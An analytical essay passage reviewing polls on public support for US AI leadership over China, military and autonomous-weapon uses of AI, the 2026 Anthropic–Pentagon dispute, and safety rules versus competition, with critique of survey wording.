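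Support may not have fallen by 29 points between the two surveys. A rating of 6 is barely above the middle of RAND's scale, so someone who chose it would probably tell Pew that leadership was "somewhat important". Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that 34% gave that answer. Adding them to the 43% gives 77%, which is a fairer comparison with RAND's 72%. The two surveys also look more alike when RAND's ratings are sorted into three groups.

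| Strength of view | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | RAND, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Extremely or very important: 43% | 9 or 10: 44% |
| Moderate | Somewhat important: 34% | 5 to 8: 40% |
| Weak | Not too or not at all important: 22% | 0 to 4: 15% |

Nobody knows exactly which RAND rating corresponds to Pew's "very important", so the table shows only that the two surveys can be reconciled. Opinion may still have changed a little. The highest answer on each scale was also worded differently. In RAND's survey, 37% chose 10, which meant that leadership was critical to the national interest, while 22% told Pew that leadership was extremely important.

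If anything, the order of Pew's questions should have raised its figure, because Pew asked about the importance of leading right after asking whether China or the United States was more advanced, when people had just thought about a rival. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In all three surveys, between seven and eight in ten Americans attach at least some importance to leading.

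RAND goes further and says the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. Its figures don't establish that, because it asked people to rate AI leadership on its own, not to rank it against other priorities. As a rough comparison, the Reagan survey found that 57% of Americans considered it extremely important to have the most powerful military in the world, and another 30% somewhat important. The survey had no "very important" option, so the 57% probably includes people who would have chosen it. That is still well above Pew's 43% for AI, which combines "extremely" and "very". Americans seem to care about leading in AI, but less than about military supremacy.

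### Who wants to lead most?

Pew found that groups differ widely in how much they care whether their country leads in AI. Those who care most are often not those who think their country is behind.

| Group | Leading is extremely or very important | Leading is not too or not at all important | China is more advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 14% | 30% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 29% | 43% |
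| Men | 50% | 18% | 31% |
| Women | 36% | 25% | 41% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% | Not published |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 26% | 36% | Not published |

Democrats and women are more likely than Republicans and men to think that China is ahead in AI, but they care less about the US leading. Race framing relies on people wanting to catch up when they hear they are falling behind. If this were the main reason for wanting to lead, Democrats and women should care more. Perhaps people who care about leading prefer to believe that their country is ahead. Republicans may also have been more optimistic about the country in general while a Republican was president. In the Reagan survey, 69% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats thought the country was heading in the right direction.

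These are averages for groups, and individuals could follow a different pattern. Among Democrats, for example, those who think China is ahead may well be the keenest for the US to lead. Pew could check this by comparing each person's answers to the two questions.

Young adults are the only age group in which more people dismiss the importance of leading in AI than strongly endorse it. Their views of China may be part of the reason. In the Reagan survey, 62% of people under 30 saw China as an enemy, compared with 86% of those aged 65 and over. The oldest group also grew up during the Cold War, when competition over technology was a normal part of politics. If those memories matter, support for leading in AI will probably decline as today's young adults replace older generations, but it won't if people become more concerned with national power as they age. One survey can't show which explanation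 is right.

Republicans may place more importance on AI leadership than Democrats because they care more about national strength in general. Having the world's most powerful military was extremely important to 77% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats, a wider gap than the one over AI. Views of China can explain little of the AI gap, because 78% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats saw China as an enemy.

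Half of Americans with a bachelor's degree thought it was extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, compared with 39% of those without one. Graduates were also more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, by 62% to 46%. Some of them may want their country to lead so that it is among the richer ones. However, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to expect a wider gap, and they were less keen for their country to lead.

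### Does knowing more about AI make people more competitive?

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The ratings were almost identical to those on American leadership, with 38% giving the highest rating and 72% giving at least 6 out of 10. However, RAND found that answers to the two questions relate differently to how much people know about AI.

People rated their own familiarity with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. RAND estimated how the two attitudes varied with familiarity among people of the same sex, education and age. Without this adjustment, age might have hidden the effect of familiarity, because older people care more about their country leading and younger people are probably more familiar with AI.

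With the adjustment, people who were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that many Americans want their country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about China comes from broader feelings about China rather than fears about AI.

This is plausible. If people had mainly learned from familiarity that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, their worry about China should have grown too. A lack of room at the top of the scale can't explain the result either, because nearly the same share of people gave the highest rating on both questions. The explanation also fits with how steady American opinion of China has been. In the Reagan surveys, the share calling China an enemy stayed between 75% and 77% from 2022 to 2025, while AI went from a specialist subject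 to an everyday one.

The evidence for a difference is weaker than RAND's conclusion suggests, though. Its chart shows worry about China also rising slightly with familiarity. The other line rises more clearly, but the difference between the two slopes may be due to chance, and RAND reports no test of it. Familiarity might not be the cause either. People who are enthusiastic about technology may both try more AI products and want their country to excel at making them.

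If familiarity with AI makes people more eager for their country to lead, support for leading should be growing. Gallup found that 68% of American adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% a year earlier. RAND could test this by repeating its survey questions.

Many Americans want to hold China back as well as to lead. In the Reagan survey, 65% of Americans favoured strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 30% were opposed. When asked which should have priority in semiconductor trade, 55% chose preventing China's military from developing advanced AI, and 36% chose making sure American companies could sell their technology abroad. Mentioning the Chinese military probably raised the 55% figure, and neither question mentioned that restricting sales might weaken America's own lead.

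Two-thirds of the public may have wanted strict limits, but evidently not strongly enough to stop the Trump administration from relaxing them.

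## Do people support military uses of AI?

People may want their country to lead in AI without wanting its army to use it. The broadest evidence comes from nine countries, where people rated most of the military uses they were shown as more appropriate than not. They were most doubtful about weapons that attack without a person's approval. In the United States, those doubts weaken when people hear that other countries are building such weapons.

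### Six uses, from satellite images to autonomous weapons

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 adults between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Ipsos recruited them from its online panels and set quotas for sex, age and region, so the results describe internet users at best. The survey did not cover several places where military AI matters a great deal, such as Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India.

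Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three non-lethal and three lethal, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Within each group, each successive use gave AI a larger part in the decision. The nine-country column below is the simple average of the national figures.

| Use of AI | Type | Nine countries | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal, AI informs | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
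| Recommending safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, a person decides | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, AI acts | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Lethal, AI informs | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Lethal, a person decides | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
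| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, AI acts | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and fully autonomous lethal force lowest of all. Average ratings fell by 0.42 points between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out alone, which is more than the total fall across the five uses rated above fully autonomous force.

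The paper gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The error matters only for Britain's average rating of the autonomous system, which at 3.89 is below the true midpoint. Every other average in the study is above 4. An average above 4 doesn't mean a majority approved, because people can still be deeply divided. American ratings were much more spread out for the autonomous system than for satellite analysis.

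With only one example of each type, it is hard to tell why support for the autonomous system was so low. Only its description mentions the absence of human intervention. The drones that disrupt communications may also act alone, but respondents could easily have pictured an operator watching them. The drop in support could therefore come from the words "without human intervention" as much as from the combination of killing and autonomy.

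The description was mild in other ways. The system was for defence and destroyed "enemy units", which could mean empty vehicles or drones. An offensive weapon that targets people would probably have scored lower.

The same respondents were much stricter about the general principle than about the example. In seven of the nine countries, average agreement that machines must never decide over life and death without human control was above 6 out of 7. Germans agreed most strongly, at 6.17, yet they rated the autonomous defence system 4.15. Anyone applying the principle strictly would have rated it close to 1. Some people may have thought that destroying enemy units doesn't count as deciding over life and death, or that switching the system on is enough human control. Others probably agreed with an attractive principle and then judged the example separately.

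The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. The share choosing "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and 12% of the sample rated none of the six uses. Those who rated none were more likely to be women, older or less educated. They also saw fewer benefits in AI and had stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons. If they had answered, support would probably have been somewhat lower, especially in France.

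Comparisons between countries are only approximate, because people with the same opinion may use the scale differently in different places. Still, other surveys have also found relatively high support in China. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports a 2018 Ipsos survey on the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Across the 26 countries, 22% of respondents were in favour and 61% were opposed. Support was 32% in China and 50% in India.

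Nobody has asked the same question about these weapons in both 2018 and 2026, so it is unclear whether people have become more accepting of them. In 2018, Ipsos asked about lethal weapons that choose their own targets, and 60% of Chinese respondents were opposed. The average Chinese rating in 2026 was nearly 5, but that question described a defence system.

### Which attitudes go with support?

Before collecting their data, Jungherr and colleagues wrote down which attitudes they expected to go with support for military AI. They tested these predictions with a regression, which compares people who differ in one attitude but are alike in all the others measured. Each number below is the difference in support, on the 7-point scale, that goes with a one-point difference in the attitude.

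| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Hawkishness | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Belief in the benefits of AI matters most. If two people are otherwise alike but one rates those benefits at 6 and the other at 3, the first person's average support for military AI will be about 1.35 points higher (3 × 0.45). That difference is much larger than the 0.76-point gap between satellite analysis and autonomous killing in the nine-country averages.

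The next factor is hawkishness, a general readiness to see military force as necessary and legitimate. The researchers measured it with statements such as the claim that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. A hawkish person who is unimpressed by AI may therefore still want the army to have it.

Moral opposition to lethal autonomous weapons makes almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together. People who think these weapons are wrong are about as willing as anyone else to let an army analyse satellite images with AI. They are less supportive of the autonomous system when it is considered alone, but even there, moral opposition makes much less difference than belief in the benefits of AI. This suggests that campaigns against "killer robots" are unlikely to turn people against military AI in general by appealing to moral horror.

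The paper suggests that experience with everyday AI, such as smart toasters, may shape attitudes more than fear of killer robots. This goes beyond the evidence, because the regression includes beliefs about AI's benefits but not experience of using it. Two of the four statements about benefits are also closely related to defence: that AI will help governments plan and manage crises, and that it will help humanity deal with threats to its existence. People who agree with those statements may already be thinking of security.

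Nationality matters much less than these attitudes. Only about 4.8% of the variation in support is between countries (a variance of 0.079, compared with 1.57 among people within a country). A typical country is about 0.28 points from the overall average, while a typical person is about 1.25 points from their own country's average (both figures are standard deviations).

Controlling for people's attitudes in the regression removes roughly half of the small difference between countries. For example, Chinese respondents are more hawkish than Europeans and see more benefits in AI, so their higher support needs no explanation specific to China.

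### Russia matters in some countries, China in none

If rivalry drove support for military AI, people who distrust a rival power should support it more. Jungherr and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world, and compared the answers with support for military AI in each country.

In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. In the United States and Britain, people who trusted the United States were more supportive. Perhaps they expect America, or an alliance it leads, to use military AI responsibly.

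These links are weak. In Finland, support is about 0.3 points higher among people with no trust in Russia than among those with complete trust. Across the whole sample, it is about one point higher among the most hawkish respondents than among the most dovish. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it involved 27 estimates. One or two might look meaningful by chance, but six did, so the pattern is probably not all noise.

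The link between distrust of Russia and support for military uses of AI is about as strong in Spain, at the other end of Europe from Russia, as in Finland, which has a long border with it. In Britain, there is no clear link. The strength of the link therefore doesn't simply depend on how much danger a country faces from Russia.

Distrust of China had no clear link with support for military uses of AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. This is striking because American politicians mostly justify the AI race by pointing to China. Talk of China could still have an effect, since general distrust of China may influence people's views only when a question or speech connects it with weapons.

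### Why would people who fear AI want armies to use it?

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, even of the autonomous lethal system. They had predicted that these people would be less supportive.

The statements about risk concerned unemployment, manipulated voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity. Someone who expects AI to destroy office jobs has no particular reason to object to an army using it to find evacuation routes. This makes the result less odd, but it would only explain why perceived risk didn't reduce support for military uses. It wouldn't explain why the two were positively linked.

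One explanation in the paper is a security dilemma, in which each country arms itself because it fears the others. People who think AI is dangerous would then support military AI because they expect rivals to build it anyway and don't want their own army to go without it. Some people surely think this way, but other results from the same survey count against this as the main explanation. If it were, distrust of China should matter somewhere in the results, and people with less confidence in the international order should be keener on military AI, but they were less keen.

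Another possibility is that people who pay attention to AI see it as powerful for both good and ill, and so give high ratings to its benefits, its risks and its military usefulness. Knowing more about AI could have the same effect. Neither idea has been properly tested, because the survey didn't measure how closely people followed AI or how much they knew about it.

Acquiescence bias deserves more attention as an explanation. A habit of choosing high numbers would by itself link risks, benefits and support, and the data show signs of it. Taiwanese respondents gave an average of 5.48 out of 7 to the statement that military force is never justified, and 5.31 to the statement that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. Germans and Italians also leaned towards agreeing with both. The same habit would help explain why confidence in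 the international order, which the researchers also expected to lower support, raised it by the same 0.10.

Ipsos removed respondents who rushed or gave identical answers down a page, but that doesn't remove a milder tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. Repeating the survey with half the risk statements worded in reverse would show how much of the link remains. For now, a link of 0.10 is too small and ambiguous to support the claim that fear of AI makes people favour its military use.

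### What if other countries are building them?

There is better evidence that the idea of foreign competition affects opinion on autonomous weapons, and researchers have argued for a decade about what the evidence means. The argument began as a legal one, after Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such weapons, appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". If the public finds autonomous weapons abhorrent, the clause may count against them.

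A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons (Duck of Minerva, *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, 2016). Michael Horowitz gave people reasons for using the weapons in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, as he explained in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

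Carpenter preferred neutral, open-ended questions, arguing that if a question gives people a justification, it measures how persuasive the justification is rather than their conscience. Horowitz replied that no question is neutral, because people asked about autonomous weapons may object to the weapons rather than the autonomy. He added that politicians will give people reasons in a real debate anyway.

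Carpenter's survey and Horowitz's experiments largely measured different things. The survey captured first reactions, which are the relevant evidence for the legal argument. The experiments were closer to a political campaign in which people hear only one side.

Two polls show how much mentioning foreign weapons can change people's answers. In August 2018 Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then asked again supposing that adversaries were already developing them. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked about autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, and Vigers and Lall report the answers in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

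| Survey of Americans | Support, no mention of other countries | Support if others are developing them | Opposed, no mention | Opposed if others are developing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings 2018 | 30% | 45% | 39% | 25% |
| Gallup 2025 | 39% | 53% | 48% | 32% |

Support rose by about 15 points in both polls, and opposition fell by about a third. In Gallup's survey of 3,128 adults, strong support roughly doubled, rising 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Although the headline mentions China, Gallup asked about other countries in general.

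Neither poll was a randomised experiment. In the Brookings poll, the same people answered both questions. Someone who has just said no may take the follow-up as an invitation to reconsider. Others may stick to their original answer to seem consistent, which would make the shift look too small. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) included an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons, but so did telling them that allies were.

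Fear is unlikely to explain the result for allies, since few Americans expect to be attacked with British or French weapons. A weapon may seem more normal, or more likely to work, if friendly democracies are building it. DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that security concerns can override opposition to weapons many people consider taboo. They may be right about rivals, but some of the effect could come from hearing that anyone is building the weapons. Asking about a country that is neither friend nor enemy, such as Brazil, would help test this.

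The researchers also found that foreign competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want a weapon and also want limits on it, as with missiles during the Cold War. The study may have missed a small effect. For example, if the researchers split the sample into three equal groups, a difference of less than about five points between two of them could be due to chance.

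### How firm is the opposition?

In Gallup's poll, 32% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons even when other countries were developing them. Some presumably object on moral grounds regardless of what rivals do, while others may just doubt that the weapons would work.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, sort opponents by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction and whether they object to the weapon itself or to its effects. A pacifist engineer might think it inherently wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, and no test result would change her mind. A doctor might be just as morally convinced that civilians must not suffer, but could come to accept a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

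In two large American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common but that opponents of AI weapons had different reasons. Some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians. Moral language in a survey answer is therefore poor evidence that the respondent won't change their mind. Better technology could reduce some of the opposition without any mention of rival countries, and a well-publicised massacre by a malfunctioning weapon could restore it.

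An experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China supports the idea that the risk of mistakes affects public support for autonomous weapons. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied what they told people about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were again the most supportive.

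This doesn't contradict the effect of foreign competition, because an aggressive state may have no autonomous weapons of its own. People seem to care more about whether others already have the technology, and whether it hits the right target, than about whom their side would use it against.

Most of the research on foreign competition comes from the United States, the world's strongest military power, so the 15-point shift may not apply elsewhere. People in Spain, for example, might react quite differently to news of a Chinese weapon, especially since Spain would be unlikely to fight China alone.

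### Americans expect AI attacks but doubt that AI makes them safer

In the same Gallup survey, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. The question was easy to agree with, because it covered two decades and an "attack" could mean anything from hacking a power station to a missile strike.

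If nearly everyone already expects foreign AI attacks, people can't learn much from a survey question that mentions other countries' weapons. The effect of foreign competition looks more like a framing effect, in which people are reminded of a threat they already believed in. A politician who talks about foreign AI weapons may therefore gain support without convincing anyone of anything new.

Many Americans expect AI-fueled attacks, but they are divided on whether AI will help national security. Vigers and Lall report that 37% thought advances in AI would make national security risks better, 41% thought they would make them worse, and 15% expected no real difference. People were more hopeful about science, where 61% expected AI to help. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that 43% expected it to help the economy.

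People of all ages and both parties expected attacks, but women, Democrats and younger adults were less likely to support autonomous weapons and more pessimistic about AI's effect on national security. A fear shared across groups can't explain why some support these weapons more than others. The groups may differ in how much they trust the technology or the people in charge of it. AI users were more optimistic about national security than non-users, which fits the nine-country finding that people who believe in AI's benefits are more likely to support its military use.

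Gallup also asked Americans whether AI would improve or reduce the quality of five kinds of military work. More people expected improvement than decline in detecting threats, analysing intelligence and using weapons safely and efficiently. Opinion was more evenly split on military strategy and choosing personnel. Between 20% and 32% said they didn't know, depending on the task.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

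In a contract dispute in February 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to grant broader access or lose a contract worth $200 million, but Anthropic refused.

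Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a security danger. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that he did so hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon and claimed to have secured every safety term Anthropic had wanted, and more. Anthropic sued the government in March.

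More Americans sided with Anthropic than with the government. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 50% said penalising Anthropic was government overreach that would set a dangerous precedent, while 35% said it was necessary for national security. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters polled two weeks later sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

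Many of these opinions were probably based on little knowledge. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, but 85% took a side on the penalties, so at least 41% of all respondents took a side without knowing much about the dispute. Change Research named Hegseth, which made it easy for such people to answer according to what they think of the Trump administration.

The dispute also combined two limits that the public may not value equally. Data for Progress polled voters in March for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposed the government's position. In that poll, 53% said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations, and 66%, including 52% of Republicans, said the same about access for analysing Americans' personal data. Some of Anthropic's support may therefore have come from people who cared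 about their own privacy and had no strong view on weapons.

Opinion on the weapons themselves depends on the options pollsters offer. In *New Poll*, Rocco reports for another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. That principle is easy to accept, like the one that Germans endorsed so strongly, and it does not specify how much judgment counts as "meaningful". In the ITIF poll, only 21% supported both developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, well below the 39% who told Gallup that they supported developing them. ITIF concludes that people want research but not deployment. Someone can hold both views, for instance if they want the military to understand a weapon that it may face.

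Democrats and Republicans differed more over autonomous weapons than over the threat from abroad. In both parties, 55% were very concerned that other countries would use AI militarily against the United States, but 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement. Republican politicians who want such weapons can appeal to a fear of foreign military AI that Democrats share, though many Republican voters are uneasy about the weapons themselves.

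Someone might also side with Anthropic and support its two limits, yet think it wrong that a private supplier had to impose them. Daniel Castro of ITIF argued that any AI capability essential to defence should be debated openly and then written into law, which would make the rules clear to both the military and its suppliers.

The government punished Anthropic despite public sympathy for the company, and by May the military had signed agreements with eight AI companies. The dispute still fits the nine-country results. Anthropic was already helping the military and objected to only two uses, including the one that people in every country liked least. OpenAI was eager to say that it had obtained the same limits, which suggests it also thought voters, customers or its own staff would mind if it hadn't.

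## Would people accept falling behind a rival for the sake of safety rules?

One objection to national safety rules for AI companies is that they would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. When pollsters ask Americans to choose, more people favour the rules than favour racing China. About 80% choose the rules when told only that development would be slower, but support falls to around half when people are told that China might take the lead.

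### The argument that rules help China

One argument against AI safety rules is that testing and paperwork take time that Chinese companies don't lose, and that a Chinese lead would do America more harm than the rules would prevent. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, among those who have warned that regulation could make America lose its lead. Trump has also used the argument to resist the slowdown that even some AI companies' leaders want, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

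The second step in the argument is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese companies have to register their algorithms and pass security assessments. It is unclear how much these requirements delay them compared with any likely American rule.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States can regulate AI without giving up its lead. He thinks every other national security priority depends on that lead, and he would protect it by stopping China from using American chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and models. In his view, a bigger lead would give the United States room to regulate at home.

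McGuire's argument depends on American chip controls being effective. Chinese developers closed much of the gap with American ones in 2024 while the controls were in force, though they might have closed it faster without them. If McGuire is right, the United States can adopt safety rules without falling behind, and voters need never make the choice posed in trade-off questions.

### When the only cost is slower development

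In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between rules for AI and faster development, in a question that didn't mention a rival. Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to maintain safety and data-security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% weren't sure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

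In the same survey, 79% thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, so at least 59% of Americans must have wanted both the lead and the safety rules. That is about three-quarters of those who wanted the lead. A politician who cites support for American leadership in AI as support for deregulation is therefore misreading most of the people who want American leadership.

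The word "maintain" makes Gallup's 80% less impressive than it looks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount, and 8% too much. People in the first two groups, 91% of the total, could all choose to maintain the rules. The United States also had no comprehensive AI law to maintain. Gallup's result shows that few people would remove safeguards for speed, but not that four in five would accept a demanding new law.

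Support for more AI regulation is high when survey questions don't mention a drawback. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens and found that 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. Trade-off questions test how much of this 75% support remains when stricter rules come with a drawback, such as falling behind a rival.

In Gallup's survey, 56% of the few people who favoured speed trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 30% of those who preferred to keep the rules. Some supporters of speed may want fast development whatever other countries do, because they expect AI to work well.

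### When the question names China

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters, chosen at random from a national voter file, to choose between a careful approach to AI that would manage risks to the United States and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In March 2026, RMG Research instead mentioned China as part of a risk. It asked 1,000 registered voters online which was the bigger risk, light regulation or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead (Napolitan News Service, 2026, *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters*).

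The conservative America's New Majority Project asked about limits on AI development twice in the same undated poll, the second time after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader.

| Poll of Americans | What the question said about China | Favoured rules or caution | Favoured speed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Nothing | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Speed would keep America ahead | About 80% | About 20% | Almost none |
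| America's New Majority Project, first question | Nothing | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| America's New Majority Project, second question | China might become the leader | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Strict rules might let China lead | 43% (light rules are the bigger risk) | 33% (strict rules are the bigger risk) | 23% |

Merely mentioning China doesn't turn voters against caution, since the Fox result is about the same as Gallup's. The Fox question gave China as a reason to go fast but didn't state that a careful America would lose, so voters could choose caution and still assume that their country would stay ahead. RMG's question presented a Chinese lead as a possible consequence of strict rules, and far fewer people sided with regulation.

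Some of the difference comes from people who couldn't decide. Fox's interviewers apparently didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, while almost a quarter of RMG's respondents said they weren't sure. Among RMG's respondents who took a side, 57% thought light regulation was the bigger risk, which is still much lower than Fox's 80%.

Change Research asked more directly about losing the lead. In April 2026 it surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead in AI to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 it had surveyed 2,299 voters and found that majorities in each party favoured stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. Swartz concludes that voters want both the lead and domestic safety rules, but that most choose safety when they can't have both. This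 seems to describe accurately what people say in surveys, although RMG's result shows that the majority may be narrow.

### Two wordings side by side

The Gallup and RMG questions appear to measure the same trade-off, but almost every part of them differs.

| Part of the question | Gallup, 2025 | Napolitan News Service, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How it described regulation | Maintaining "rules for AI safety and data security" | "Imposing strict government regulations" |
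| What regulation might cost | AI would develop more slowly | Countries like China might become the world leader |
| The alternative | Developing AI as quickly as possible, with fewer rules | Letting companies develop AI with "limited government regulation" |
| What people had to judge | What the government should prioritise | Which risk is bigger |

Gallup's wording makes the rules easy to choose. People tend to prefer keeping what they have, and "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist. "Data security" appeals to anyone who worries about stolen bank details, including people with no view on advanced AI. The question also pairs a mild drawback to keeping the rules with an extreme alternative, so someone who would trim a few rules to speed things up a little has no answer that fits.

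By contrast, RMG's wording mostly pushes people against strict rules. "Imposing" and "strict" make regulation sound heavy-handed, and the question names something that might go wrong under strict rules but nothing that might go wrong under light ones. The phrase "letting companies develop AI" probably increases support for rules, though, because it may remind people that they don't trust technology companies.

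RMG also asked people to compare risks, which is different from asking what the government should do. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 43% said that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater safety risk than rapid development at home. When asked about the subject again, only 33% wanted rapid development. At least 10% of the sample must therefore have feared Chinese leadership more but not chosen rapid development. The 33% may therefore include people who would keep strict rules despite the risk from China.

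A pollster could find out which of these differences matters by changing one at a time. For example, half of a sample could read Gallup's original question, and the other half a version with "even if China takes the lead" in place of the wording about slower development.

### How much can the prospect of Chinese leadership change opinion?

The poll by America's New Majority Project is the best evidence here for the view that the China argument persuades people. After respondents considered the threat, support for limits fell by 16 points and support for rapid development rose by 14, cutting the lead for limits from 47 points to 17. These shifts are about as large as those in the polls that mentioned foreign AI weapons.

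According to the project's summary, the Chinese threat can "soften support for restrictions", but rapid development remained a minority position. Half the voters still wanted limits after hearing the case against them. A campaign against regulation could use this argument to narrow the gap considerably, but it would need another argument to win a majority.

The same people answered both times in this poll, as in the Brookings poll on AI in warfare, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. As the project describes it, the poll also left out any reply from the other side, such as the point that China regulates its AI companies too, whereas voters in an election would hear both sides.

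Young voters were the least worried about China leading in AI, with only 23% of Generation Z, the youngest group, considering Chinese leadership the greater safety risk. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were also more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose a careful approach. This fits with how little young adults care about American leadership in AI. But they do not reliably support strict rules. In a June 2026 poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted compulsory government review of the most capable models, compared with 65% of all voters.

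### Rules at home and limits on exports

Many of the people who want safety rules at home also want to keep American AI away from rivals. TIME reports a poll of 1,040 Americans that the AI Policy Institute commissioned in June 2024. In that poll, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support for a ban was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats.

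That November, Morning Consult polled 4,005 adults for TechNet, which represents companies that sell AI. According to Axios, 62% supported a ban on exporting AI products to hostile foreign countries. This agrees with the poll by the AI Policy Institute, which wants a more cautious approach to AI. Agreement between groups with such different interests is good evidence that the majority is real. The word "hostile" must have increased support, since few people want to sell anything powerful to a hostile country.

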